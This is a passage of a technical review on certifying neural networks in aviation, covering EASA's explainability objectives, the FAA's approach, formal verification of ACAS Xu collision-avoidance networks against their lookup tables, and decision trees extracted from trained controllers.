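The most complete description of a neural network is a list of its weights, but a certifier who has all of them still can't tell how the network will behave on a wet runway. The certifier needs a description at some intermediate level of detail, such as a set of rules or a ranking of inputs. EXP-01 to EXP-03 leave the choice of description to the applicant, who identifies the certifier's needs and the methods for meeting them. EASA can reject the choice, but it has not published a test for whether a description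 is detailed enough for approval.

Boeing's description of MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim shows the risk of letting the applicant choose an explanation's level of detail. Under EASA's objectives, the applicant would at least have to write down what each reader needs, and a certifier could object to that before seeing the explanation.

### Whether an explanation is true

EXP-17 requires the applicant to ensure that an explanation is valid. For many objectives, Issue 02 describes an "anticipated means of compliance", a method EASA expects to accept. It describes none for EXP-17, so an applicant has to propose a method, and EASA has no published method to compare it with. EASA's announcements of the 2025 proposal and of Issue 03 don't mention a method either.

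The omission matters because a false explanation can do harm even when the output is right. Suppose the runway alert correctly tells a crew to go around and gives the reason as "too fast", but the network was responding to a strong tailwind. The crew return at a lower speed and land in the same direction. The tailwind is still there, so they may again need more runway than they have.

An engineer could check the explanation by running the network again with a normal approach speed and the other inputs unchanged. If the predicted stopping point moves back onto the runway, speed mattered, but if it hardly moves, the explanation "too fast" was wrong. However, changing only one input can produce a combination that never occurs in flight, such as a very heavy aircraft approaching very slowly. That combination may be outside the design domain, where nobody has shown that the network works, so its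 answer there is weak evidence. Researchers have better measures of fidelity, especially for simple models fitted to complicated ones, but EASA has not said which it would accept or what score would be enough.

Issue 02 treats learning assurance as a prerequisite for explanation. This order makes sense, because a faithful explanation of a bad network still describes bad reasoning. Such an explanation may sometimes help, since a pilot who reads "runway wet" and can see that the runway is dry has good reason to ignore the alert. But EASA can't approve a system on the assumption that pilots will catch its mistakes in the last seconds of a landing.

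EASA's draft requires explanation in addition to learning assurance, so an applicant can't use an explanation to make up for missing tests or poor data. Extra safety measures can, however, compensate for an incomplete explanation. Under the British nuclear rule, by contrast, stronger evidence of one kind can sometimes compensate for weaker evidence of another.

### How critical a learned function may be

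EASA also limits how serious a learned system's failure may be. Under Issue 02, it will initially accept only applications whose learned part contains no items at Level A or Level B, the two most demanding assurance levels. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute this to limited operating experience and the lack of accepted assurance techniques. They also report that an applicant can't claim a lower level for a learned part merely because it belongs to a larger system.

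Under these limits, EASA could still approve more critical software than the Collins cruising-altitude network, which was approved in the US at Level D. At Level C, learning assurance would also have to replace traceable low-level requirements, which the Collins project didn't need.

The amount of testing needed supports a limit somewhere around Level C. Suppose each flight lasts two hours and ends in one landing. Level C's target of 10⁻⁵ failures per flight hour then allows two failures per 100,000 landings. To show this with 99 per cent confidence by testing alone, a team would need about 230,000 landings without a failure. An airline group could record that many, but the same calculation for Level A gives 2.3 billion landings.

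Conventional software doesn't have to pass such a test, but a learned model will usually have some measurable error even if its developers do everything properly. SAE International and EUROCAE even call safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". If so, the number of available test cases limits what an applicant can show in practice, unless the applicant can also rely on some other kind of evidence.

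The proposed regulation seems to keep the limit. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, EASA said the proposal initially restricts the criticality of AI systems, but didn't specify a level. The proposal also rules out safety-related systems that keep learning in service. Developers have to retrain a model on the ground and introduce the new version as a controlled change. When EASA announced Issue 03, it described new techniques and more autonomy but didn't mention higher criticality.

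A more autonomous system isn't necessarily more critical, so the two limits can change separately. A drone that inspects an empty field by itself is at Level 3, but its failure may do little damage, while bad advice to a pilot from a Level 1 network could be catastrophic if the pilot can't check it. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035, or any system without human override before 2050.

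### The pilots' objection

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule. It told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose inputs, processing and decisions people can't understand or track, are unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance. It also objects to rules that might give an AI system even limited authority where safety is at stake. Level 2 gives AI this authority by letting it act automatically while a person oversees it.

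The association argues that calling a system "AI" should not exempt its maker from the standards that apply to everything else on board. If engineers can understand a conventional flight computer, they should be able to understand its replacement. EASA agrees that AI must not lower safety standards, but it doesn't accept that an incomplete understanding rules a system out. Issue 02 lists the limits of human comprehension among the challenges to manage.

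Taken literally, the association's rule would exclude most neural networks, including some that might prevent accidents. A network that detects other aircraft in a camera image may have no equivalent in readable code. If pilots can see its output and ignore it, the case for banning it is weak. The association's argument is stronger for systems that act by themselves, because a pilot may have only a few seconds to find out what is happening.

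Readable code doesn't guarantee that pilots will understand a system. Engineers could read every line of MCAS, but the pilots' manual didn't explain it. Pilots and certifiers need partly different things from an explanation, and a rule against black boxes would mostly help certifiers. The objectives on the timing and level of detail of explanations may help pilots more.

Companies already use explanation as a selling point. In September 2026, EASA invited conference delegates in Cologne to vote on ten AI systems chosen from 50 entries. One of them, by Kairós Aeroespacial, helps crews compare options. Ryan reports that the company intends crews to be able to trace the system's reasoning and leaves the decision to the pilot. Under EXP-17, the company would also have to show that the reasoning on the screen is what produced the advice.

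### The American approach

The FAA has no equivalent objectives on explanation. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its approach as bottom-up, meaning that the agency settles the evidence for each application separately and expects general standards to follow. The FAA's 2024 roadmap starts with uses whose failure would matter little. In it, the agency also tells people not to treat AI as if it were a person, because responsibility belongs to the designers. Certification will require decisions that trace to requirements and that humans can understand or oversee, so the FAA could accept a system that nobody fully understands, provided that someone can supervise it.

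The FAA's list of six characteristics includes the four measurements of a finished network that it has asked industry for, a statistical measure of confidence, and a description of the model's behaviour. The FAA calls behaviour "intended" when the input is inside the operational design domain and "unintended" when it is outside. These terms are awkward for failures inside the domain, which nobody intends. If the runway alert fails on an ordinary wet runway, for example, they would class the failure as an error in intended behaviour.

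None of the six is an explanation. This has an advantage, because another team can repeat a measurement of error and get the same answer, while two experts can disagree about what a heatmap shows. But measurements can miss a fault that the training data and the test data share. Suppose nearly all the wet-runway landings in both sets came from one mountain airport. The network might learn to treat high elevation as a sign of a wet runway and still pass its tests. A certifier who saw elevation near the top of a ranking of inputs would notice the problem and could ask for tests at wet airports near sea level.

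An explanation used this way only has to suggest a test, and the test provides the evidence, so the explanation can be incomplete and not very accurate. This may be the most defensible use of explanations in certification at present, because it doesn't require solving the problem behind EXP-17.

### The industry standard

The two regulators could more easily accept each other's approvals if they relied on the same standard, as they do with DO-178C. The candidate is the draft standard ED-324/ARP6983, which shares EASA's ideas of learning assurance and a W-shaped process. Like Issue 02, it goes no higher than Level C, and the committee has not agreed on any guidance for Levels A and B.

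The draft drew about 1,800 comments in its first SAE ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* lists the committee's next meeting for 7 December, just over three weeks before the 31 December target date. EASA worries mainly that the standard will arrive too late to support its rules. It also insists that the standard cover air traffic systems as well as aircraft, deal with a learned component from beginning to end, and reflect what a wide range of companies actually do. The FAA objects to the draft's emphasis on the development process and prefers evidence about the finished model.

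The first issue of ED-324, once the committee publishes it, won't help much with explanations for pilots because it excludes human factors. A separate EUROCAE report on human factors has the same target date, but it is an assessment of concerns, not a standard. An applicant could follow ED-324 to show that the runway alert had learned properly, but would still have to agree with EASA on what information the alert should give the crew.

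Without a common standard, a manufacturer may have to prepare one set of evidence for EASA and another for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for manufacturers, fear that the cost would keep useful systems out of aircraft. They recommend that the two agencies run joint pilot projects and accept each other's findings where they can. They expected EASA to give its first formal approvals of AI systems by the end of 2025. When EASA described its work to the Asian and Pacific authorities in September 2026, it listed its papers, proposals and research but no approved system.

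## A collision-avoidance network checked against its full specification

EASA wants applicants to show that an explanation of a learned system is true, but hasn't said how. Engineers may not need an explanation for the much-studied networks trained for ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. The system's designers calculated its advice for hundreds of millions of situations in advance and stored it in tables. Researchers later trained small neural networks to replace the tables. Because the tables still exist, engineers can compare a network's answers with every entry.

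### A decision model, a table and a network

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS II, whose software, according to Aerospace America, runs through a long series of if-then rules. Although people could read the rules, an expert quoted by Flight Safety Foundation said that only "a small set of people" really understood the logic, and that every improvement depended on them. In 2009 the FAA began formal research on a successor, ACAS X, whose designers state what they want to avoid and let a computer work out the advice. ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft.

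The top layer of ACAS Xu is a decision model of a kind known as a Markov decision process. It gives the probability of each way the two aircraft might move next and puts a cost on bad outcomes, with a collision costing far more than an unnecessary turn. From this, a computer calculates the expected cost *Q* of giving advice *a* in situation *s*:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

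Here *c* is the immediate cost and *P* is the probability that situation *s′* comes next. The last term is the cost of the best advice in *s′*, and the sum is over all situations that could come next.

The system's advice depends on the penalties its designers assign to collisions and turns. As an invented example, suppose the penalty is 10,000 for a collision, 5 for a weak turn and 15 for a strong turn. The chance of a collision is 1 in 500 if the aircraft carries on, 1 in 2,000 after a weak turn and 1 in 10,000 after a strong turn. The expected penalties are then 20, 10 and 16, so the system advises a weak turn. If the designers had set the collision penalty at 2,000, the expected penalties would be 4, 6 and 15.2, and the system would advise carrying on.

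The second layer is the lookup table, which holds the results. ACAS Xu can tell the aircraft to carry on ("clear of conflict") or to make a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Each entry gives a penalty for each of these five options in one situation, and the system picks the option with the lowest penalty. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes five tables, one for each piece of advice the system could have given last. Each table covers 41 distances, 39 values for each of two angles, 12 speeds for each aircraft and 10 values for the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. This gives almost 90 million situations and 944 megabytes per table.

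Aircraft computers have too little memory for this. The latest versions of one flight management computer have 512 megabytes (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*). Engineers therefore add a third layer, a neural network trained to give the table's answers in much less space. In an early prototype, 45 networks totaling less than 3 megabytes replaced a table of over 2 gigabytes.

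### Reluplex and the ten properties

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) ran the first formal verification of these networks in *Reluplex*. Each network has 300 hidden units that output either zero or a weighted sum. If an analyst knew which units output zero, the network would reduce to linear formulas. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one.

Reluplex is a program that delays choosing between the combinations. It tests a property by searching for an input that violates the property. The program lets some units temporarily break the zero-or-sum rule, then repairs them, and it splits the problem into two cases only when a unit repeatedly needs repair. If the search ends without finding a violation, the property holds for every input in the region, including those between the table's entries.

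Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on most of the networks and some on only one:

- Six held on every network tested. For example, the networks never advise carrying on when the intruder is directly ahead under certain conditions.
- One held on 41 networks, but Reluplex ran out of time on the other four.
- One, about strong turns when the aircraft are far apart in altitude, ran out of time on the only network tested.
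- Two failed. The researchers judged one of these failures acceptable, because the system deliberately favours repeating its previous advice. The other exposed an input on which the network disagreed with the table, and they planned to retrain it.

Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so Katz and colleagues could not fully guarantee that its proofs were sound.

The ten properties became a standard test for verification tools. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) describes a competition that gave each tool about two minutes per property, whereas the original runs had taken from seconds to days. Large networks are still hard to verify because the work can grow exponentially with the number of units. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, put the practical limit for exact methods at a few thousand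 units. They favour random sampling, which works on larger networks but only estimates how often a network fails.

The bigger weakness for a regulator is that the ten properties don't cover most situations. A network could satisfy all ten and still turn the aircraft the wrong way in a situation nobody thought to write a property for.

### Storing the exceptions

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) treated the whole table as the requirement, so they did not have to choose properties. They accepted that the network would make mistakes, found the inputs where it did so before flight, and stored the table's answers for those inputs in what they called a safety net.

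The invented table below has twelve entries. The network has learned ten of them correctly, and its wrong answers for the other two are in brackets.

| Distance | Intruder on the left | Intruder ahead | Intruder on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | Turn right | Turn right | Turn left |
| 2 km | Turn right | Turn right | Turn left (network: carry on) |
| 3 km | Carry on | Turn right (network: carry on) | Carry on |
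| 4 km | Carry on | Carry on | Carry on |

A checking program runs the network on all twelve situations and compares its outputs with the table. The program adds two entries to the store: "2 km, on the right: turn left" and "3 km, ahead: turn right". In flight, the system always checks the store first. If an intruder is 3 km ahead, the store has an entry, and the system turns right. If an intruder is 1 km away on the left, the store has no entry, so the system runs the network, which correctly outputs "turn right". The combined system now matches the table in all twelve situations.

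In this arrangement, the engineers know every exception before take-off, whereas a run-time monitor checks a controller for signs of danger during flight.

The toy network's overall score also hides where it fails. It is right in ten of twelve cases (83 per cent), but in only five of the seven that need a turn. Boniol and colleagues found the same problem in the real networks when they compared five of those that Katz's team had studied with the real tables. The networks matched the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of situations where the tables call for no turn, but in only 57 to 70 per cent of those that need one. Some of this gap may come from a difference in versions, because the networks were made for an early prototype. Even so, average agreement is a poor measure of safety when most of the table's entries call for no turn.

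### Checking 304,000 boxes

Damour and colleagues wanted to check the network between the table's entries as well as at them. They divided the situations into boxes whose corners are neighbouring table entries. The full problem has nearly 37 billion boxes, so they held both aircraft's speeds constant and considered only aircraft already at the same altitude, which left 304,000 boxes.

A box passes if, everywhere inside it, the network gives only advice that the table gives for that box. A fast tool called DeepPoly checked the boxes first. It calculates a range that must contain all of the network's outputs in a box but may be too wide, so it can prove that a box passes but not that it fails. Slower exact solvers, including Reluplex, then checked the undecided boxes. DeepPoly took about 15 minutes for each set of networks, and the exact solvers took two days or more. Boxes that still failed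 went into the store.

In 87 per cent of the boxes, the table gives only one piece of advice, so the network must give the same advice throughout. The test is looser in the rest. If the table lists "turn left" at one corner and "carry on" at another, the network may give either advice anywhere in the box, even right beside a corner where the table lists the other.

Christensen and colleagues report that the two best designs agreed with the table in 95.4 and 95.8 per cent of cases. Their networks took up about 122 and 218 megabytes, and their stores only 162 and 39 kilobytes. The looser test near boundaries may help explain why the stores are so small. The network sizes are puzzling because the smaller design has the same shape as the prototype networks, and 45 of those fit in less than 3 megabytes. Either the 122 megabytes include much more than one such set, or the figure is wrong.

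### The German Aerospace Center's study

Damour and colleagues did not release their code. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, built an open version in 2026 and studied which networks give the smallest total size. They used two simplified public systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents.

Christensen and colleagues tried three kinds of hidden unit, between two and seven hidden layers, and between 25 and 200 units per layer. They also compared training on the full list of costs with training on only the best option. They trained each combination five times. Three to five layers of about 50 to 100 units worked best, and smaller networks did much better when they learned only the best option. The simplest kind of unit, which outputs either zero or the weighted sum of its inputs and is also used in Katz's networks, beat two newer ones. Christensen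 and colleagues think the sharp corners in its output suit a table whose advice changes abruptly.

The network was trained and tested on the same data, which included every entry in the table, so memorising the examples was the aim. Testing on the training data is normally a serious mistake because a network can memorise its examples and fail on new ones.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
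|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of store | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

By these percentages, the store holds about 7,500 exceptions for the horizontal system and 810,000 for the vertical one. Christensen and colleagues compare the totals with the 4,096 MiB (mebibytes, each slightly more than a megabyte) that a full ACAS X table needs. The horizontal total is about 860 times smaller, and the vertical total about 18 times smaller.

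This comparison makes the design look better than it is, because the simplified horizontal system fixes both speeds and has a tiny fraction of the full table's entries. A plain list of its advice, at one byte per entry, would take about 2.1 MiB, less than half the size of the networks and store together. For the vertical system, a plain list would take about 35 MiB, less than a sixth of the combined size. The vertical store is large partly because its file format uses about 280 bytes per exception. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a compact format would reduce the vertical system's total to about 20 MiB, smaller than the plain list.

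They warn that a full-scale system would be considerably larger. They estimate that, at similar spacing, the full range of ACAS Xu conditions has about 1.2 billion situations for each of the 40 networks. If the networks still got 0.35 per cent wrong, each would need about 4.2 million stored exceptions. Even at 13 bytes each, the exceptions for all 40 would take about 2.2 gigabytes, more than four times the memory of the flight computer mentioned above. The error rate of a full-scale network might be higher or lower, and can't be known until someone builds one.

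Boniol and colleagues compressed the tables without a network by using binary decision diagrams, which sort situations through a series of yes-or-no questions and merge branches that lead to the same results. Each diagram gives exactly the same advice as a table of almost 90 million entries, and its program takes 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes. The team confirmed the match by running the generated program on every entry. The code for all five tables is about 1.5 million lines long and no easier to read than the tables, but an analyst can check whether a property holds and get an exact answer, with a counterexample if it doesn't.

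The diagrams contain only the best option for each situation, which is a limitation when several intruders are near, because ACAS Xu then has to combine each option's scores across all the intruders. The German networks also learned only the best option, so they probably have the same limitation. For a single intruder, the diagrams weaken the argument for using a network.

### The safety argument

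Damour and colleagues wrote a safety case of 120 elements to go with their design. Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, then arranged the evidence to match the draft industry standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. Some of the same people worked on both papers. The main steps are:

1. Aviation authorities have recognised the standard that contains the tables, so the tables can serve as the specification.
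2. The network must match the table wherever the system uses it, the store must contain the table's answers everywhere else, and the switch between them must work.
3. The box-by-box check finds every place where the network fails its requirement, and the store corrects those failures.
4. Records of the data, training and tests show that the team developed the network in a disciplined way.
5. Simulated encounters compare the complete system with the original tables.

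In its safety case, the team raised the possible objection that matching the standard's data is not enough to show that an opaque component is safe. The simulations address this objection by comparing whole encounters, which gives some protection against a mistake in how the team set up the box-by-box check.

This argument restores much of what a neural network loses under DO-178C. Each table entry acts as a low-level requirement that a reviewer can trace to a recorded comparison with the network's output. When the comparison includes every permitted input, it also rules out unwanted functions that would appear only on untested inputs.

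The quality of the network then affects only how large the store must be. Christensen and colleagues point out that even a very bad network would be acceptable, because the store would correct all its errors. In the extreme case, the store would contain the whole table. They say the check meets or helps meet 11 of EASA's learning-assurance objectives. Some of these objectives concern the converted network that runs on the aircraft, so an applicant would have to build the store from that version or repeat the full comparison on it.

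Gabreau and colleagues call their argument their own free interpretation of the draft. The function may well need a higher assurance level than C, the draft's limit, because wrong advice could cause a collision.

### Between the grid points

Christensen and colleagues say their design has a generalisation gap of zero, meaning it performs no worse on new cases than on training cases. This is true for the entries in the table, because all of them were used in training. A real intruder, however, will almost never be exactly at a listed distance and angle.

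To deal with this, their system rounds each situation to the nearest entry. In the horizontal system, the listed distances include 5,000 and 7,000 feet, and the angles are nine degrees apart, so an intruder 6,000 feet away is treated as if it were 1,000 feet nearer or farther and up to about 470 feet to one side of its true position. When both aircraft fly head-on at the system's fixed speed, the distance between them shrinks by 1,000 feet in 2.5 seconds.

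According to Christensen and colleagues, the original system doesn't round. It interpolates, which means that it blends the costs of the surrounding entries and then picks the cheapest option. The two methods can give different advice. Suppose that in the toy example the costs at 2 km are as follows:

| Advice | Intruder ahead | Intruder on the right | Halfway between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn right | 2 | 12 | 7 |
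| Turn left | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| Carry on | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The table's best option is a right turn in the first situation and a left turn in the second. Halfway between them, interpolation gives "carry on" the best score, although it is not the best option in either entry. A system that rounds to one of the two entries would turn right or left. Both systems match the table at every entry, so checking them all can't show which system is safer in between.

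Boniol and colleagues say instead that ACAS Xu itself uses the nearest entry. An applicant would have to find out which method the standard requires. If it requires interpolation, a system that rounds has changed the specification, and the applicant needs evidence that the change is safe. Rerunning the simulated encounters with rounding would provide some of that evidence. The box check by Damour and colleagues also covers the space between entries, but it tests against the advice in the table, which an interpolating system might not follow in every box.

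The zero gap is therefore real but narrow. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee applies to the discretised design domain, and they leave a guarantee for the continuous domain to future work.

### Accepting the decision model

No reviewer can read the table's 450 million entries and judge whether the advice is good. Comparing the network with the table shows only whether the two agree, so someone still has to establish that the table is right.

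One way to check the table is to test it against properties that people understand. Boniol and colleagues checked the ten properties on the tables and found that four fail on at least one table. Katz and colleagues had checked some of these properties on only one network, so a failure elsewhere doesn't contradict their results. The property that held on 41 networks is harder to reconcile, because it fails on three of the five tables. But that property concerns the cost assigned to carrying on, and Boniol's diagrams contain no costs, so the two teams may not have tested the same statement. When a property fails, a reviewer has to decide whether the table is wrong or the property misdescribes what the aircraft should do.

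Other researchers have examined whole encounters, in which each turn changes the next situation. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) reports that the prototype networks fail such a check. A store of exceptions would remove failures caused by the network's own errors but preserve any that came from the table. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues determined the positions and movements for which ACAS X's advice is safe under precise assumptions, and verified the result by formal proof. Katz and colleagues report that developers have also run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters.

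The decision model is much shorter than the table, so a reviewer would naturally read the model. An independent team could then recalculate the table from the model with its own software and compare the results. But the reviewer may need several documents, because the algorithm description for ACAS X, listed by the standards seller GlobalSpec, does not discuss how the designers optimised the tables and refers readers to another source.

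A reviewer of the model has to judge its costs and probabilities. In the invented example above, a lower cost for collisions changed the advice from turning to carrying on. The probabilities depend on an assumption about how quickly an aircraft turns after receiving advice, much like Boeing's assumption about how pilots would react to MCAS.

ACAS Xu is also unusually easy to check. Pagetti (2022), a co-author of the 2021 study, calls it the "simplest situation" in the slides *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*, because the network stands in for something with known correct answers. A network that recognises runways in camera images has no table of correct answers for every possible image. Neither does a controller that learned to fly by trial and error, unless its developers can extract a simpler description of what it learned and show that the description is accurate.

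## Decision trees extracted from trained controllers

A controller trained by trial and error usually has no table of correct answers like the one for ACAS Xu. Engineers can instead train a second, simpler controller to imitate the first, and analyse that one. Whether the analysis is evidence about the original depends on how closely the two controllers match and how that was established.

The best-known method is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). It turns a trained neural network into a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in actions. A tree for balancing a pole on a moving cart, for example, might have only three nodes, one for the question "Is the pole tipping to the right?" and two for the actions, pushing the cart right if it is and left if it is not.

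### How VIPER builds a tree

VIPER starts with a network that already performs well and a score, Q(s, a), for each action *a* in each situation *s*. The score works like those in ACAS Xu's tables, except that it predicts future reward instead of cost. The program then goes through these steps:

1. The network plays several games, and the program records each situation and the network's action.
2. The program draws a training set from these records. It picks situations in proportion to a weight, which is the score of the network's action minus the score of the worst action.
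3. It fits a decision tree to the training set with a standard method called CART.
4. The tree plays the next games. The program records what the network would have done in each situation the tree reached, and adds this to the records.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 and finally keeps the tree that performs best.

Step 4 is necessary because the tree makes mistakes that the network doesn't, and so gets into situations that the network never encountered. Without this step, the tree would have no examples of how to recover. The step comes from an older method, DAgger.

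The weights in step 2 are new in VIPER. Each weight is the score of the network's chosen move minus the lowest score among the possible moves. In the video game Pong, the three possible moves might score 20, 20 and 19 when the ball is far away. If the network picks a move that scores 20, the weight is 1. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the scores might be 20, 5 and 4, so picking the best move gives a weight of 16. The tree is therefore trained more on the situations in which mistakes matter most.

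Bastani and colleagues show why this matters with an artificial task. In a version with 30 steps, one policy (a rule for choosing actions) differs from the best policy on a single decision and earns nothing, because the best policy's choice at that step leads to the reward. Another policy differs on 29 of the 30 decisions but reaches a different reward that is almost as large. A reviewer who ranked the two by how often they matched the best policy would choose the one that earns nothing.

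### What Bastani and colleagues verified

On Atari Pong, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes that won every point, as the network had. DAgger's tree needed 7,967 nodes to do as well. The researchers then calculated how far the inputs could shift in five game positions before the tree changed its move. Each calculation took less than three seconds. Reluplex, the program that Katz and colleagues used on ACAS Xu, was run on a neural network for the same positions. It took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of them and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

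The researchers could not prove that the Atari tree never loses, because they had no mathematical model of the game. They wrote a simpler version of Pong instead, and VIPER extracted a 31-node tree that scored perfectly in 50 trial games. A solver still found that the tree could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle could swing back and forth and miss. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree, and the solver then proved in under five seconds that the corrected tree never loses. Making the paddle slightly longer also fixed the problem.

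The original network didn't have this flaw, although the researchers say they can't know whether it had others. If engineers had verified the tree and then installed the network, they would have repaired a fault that existed only in the tree and learned nothing about any faults in the network.

The results for the cart and pole were weaker. A solver proved that a tree would keep the pole up for the first ten time steps, assuming a simplified, linear version of the physics. A stable controller also returns the pole to upright after a small disturbance. Neither the tree nor the network was stable, even though both had perfect scores, because the score only required the pole not to fall. Getting a provably stable tree required imitating a conventional controller instead of a network.

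### What longer checks found

König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, repeated the pole experiment with a tool that tracks whole regions of possible states step by step. They trained 21 trees with VIPER's method and examined three that scored close to the maximum. All three passed for ten steps, as in 2018. The tool could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and the researchers found that two of them broke the safety limits in actual runs.

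One of these trees failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting positions. A test of 1,000 runs would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a start. The failures did not show up in the score or in the short proof.

König and colleagues trace each failure they find back to an earlier state and retrain the tree from there. This raised the average number of provably safe steps from about 64 to at least 93. No tree was proven safe for 200 steps, mostly because the checking tool ran out of memory. On an easier task, driving an underpowered car out of a valley, the method produced a fully proven tree in 53 of 60 attempts, compared with 46 when the retraining ignored the failures.

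Other researchers now mostly use VIPER as a baseline. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) reports that a newer method does much better than VIPER when the tree has to be small. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) extends tree extraction to groups of controllers, such as the traffic signals at seven junctions in Ingolstadt. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) extracts rules in the programming language Prolog instead of trees.

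### Three ways to use a tree

An applicant could put an extracted tree in front of a regulator for quite different purposes:

| Relation between tree and network | What the applicant must show | What a proof about the tree establishes |
|---|---|---|
| The tree replaces the network | The tree performs well enough to do the job | The property holds for the installed controller |
| The network stays within a distance *d* of the tree on every input | A proof that covers every permitted input | The property holds for the network too, if the tree meets it with a margin of at least *d* |
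| The tree agreed with the network on samples | Tests on realistic, independent inputs | A limit on how often the two differ, and no guarantee for any untested input |

Bastani and colleagues did the first of these. They prove properties of the trees, which they propose to use as controllers, and they use the network only to train the trees.

Using a tree as the controller restores some of what a network loses under DO-178C. Programmers can write the tree as ordinary "if" statements, so coverage testing is informative again, and a reviewer can trace any decision to the branch that made it. But the thresholds come from training, so if a branch tests whether the ball is more than 13.2 units from the wall, nobody can give a reason for 13.2. The safety team would have to examine each threshold as a derived requirement, which would be manageable for a tree of 31 nodes but probably not for one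 of 769.

### A proven distance on every input

Suppose a tree never commands more than 8 degrees of rudder, and the limit is 10. If the network's command is never more than 1.5 degrees away from the tree's, the network never commands more than 9.5 degrees. The distance that matters is the largest one:

d = max |network(x) − tree(x)|, over every permitted input x

If a controller chooses between fixed options by comparing scores, the margin has to be twice as large. The network could score the tree's best option *d* lower than the tree does and the runner-up *d* higher, so the choice is certain to stay the same only if the best option leads by more than 2*d* in the tree's scores.

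In *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022) call this quantity the maximum deviation and propose it as a safety check against a trusted reference model. When both models are trees, a computer can find the maximum deviation exactly by comparing their outputs wherever a final branch of one overlaps a final branch of the other. With 16 final branches in one tree and 20 in the other, this takes at most 320 comparisons. Wei and colleagues had no comparable method for neural networks, but *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) gives a sound way to check that the outputs of two networks stay within a set distance of each other over a whole region of inputs.

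An extracted tree can sometimes match the original model exactly. A random forest is a collection of trees that vote, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes an algorithm that converts any such forest into a single tree with identical outputs. Finding this tree is hard, and it may be large.

A neural network is harder to match with a tree, because its output usually changes smoothly, whereas a tree with a fixed command on each branch jumps at every threshold. If the tree switches from 5 degrees left to 5 degrees right, a smooth network must be at least 5 degrees away from one of the two commands at the switch. The greatest distance between the tree and the network is therefore at least half the tree's largest jump. An applicant could get a closer match by putting a formula on each branch instead of a fixed command.

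A proof of this distance has to cover the network on every input, and the same tools might prove the safety property directly, without a tree. Using a tree is still worthwhile if one distance proof can support many properties, or if the property is about long sequences of decisions, which are much easier to follow through a tree.

Small differences can grow over long sequences. If one wrong command moves an aircraft by up to *e*, and each step can multiply a difference by a factor *L*, the difference after *n* steps could be as large as e × (Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1). With *e* at 10 centimetres and *L* at 1.1, it could reach 1.6 metres after 10 steps and 116 metres after 50. This is a worst case, since a good controller keeps correcting itself, but a proof has to allow for it.

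In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) build this allowance into the original controller. It is a conventional controller that repeatedly calculates the best plan for the next few steps, which can be too slow for small computers. They design it to tolerate errors in its commands up to a chosen size, then train a network to copy it with errors no larger than that, so the original's guarantees also hold for the network.

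Bounding the error between training examples requires knowing how fast each controller's output can change. Suppose the permitted error is 0.5, and the network's output is within 0.1 of the original controller's on every training example. If changing the inputs by one unit changes the original's output by at most 3 and the network's by at most 5, the error stays within the limit as long as every possible input is within (0.5 − 0.1)/(3 + 5) = 0.05 of an example. With distance measured as the largest difference in any one input, a grid of 10,000 examples is enough for four inputs that each run from 0 to 1. Ten such inputs would need a grid of 10 billion.

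The guarantee also requires the nearby example to lie on the same side of any abrupt change in the original controller's commands, which is hard to check. Such changes can occur where one of the controller's limits comes into play. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that a dense grid doesn't ensure the condition is met, and leave the spacing partly to the engineer's judgement.

### Agreement on samples

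Most published fidelity figures are of the third kind, where an engineer runs the tree and the network on the same set of inputs and counts how often they agree.

If the extracted tree and the trained controller agree on all of 30,000 independent tests, the formula for reactor tests gives 95 per cent confidence that they disagree on no more than about 1 input in 10,000. But a controller that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so the tests can't rule out an average of 3.6 disagreements an hour.

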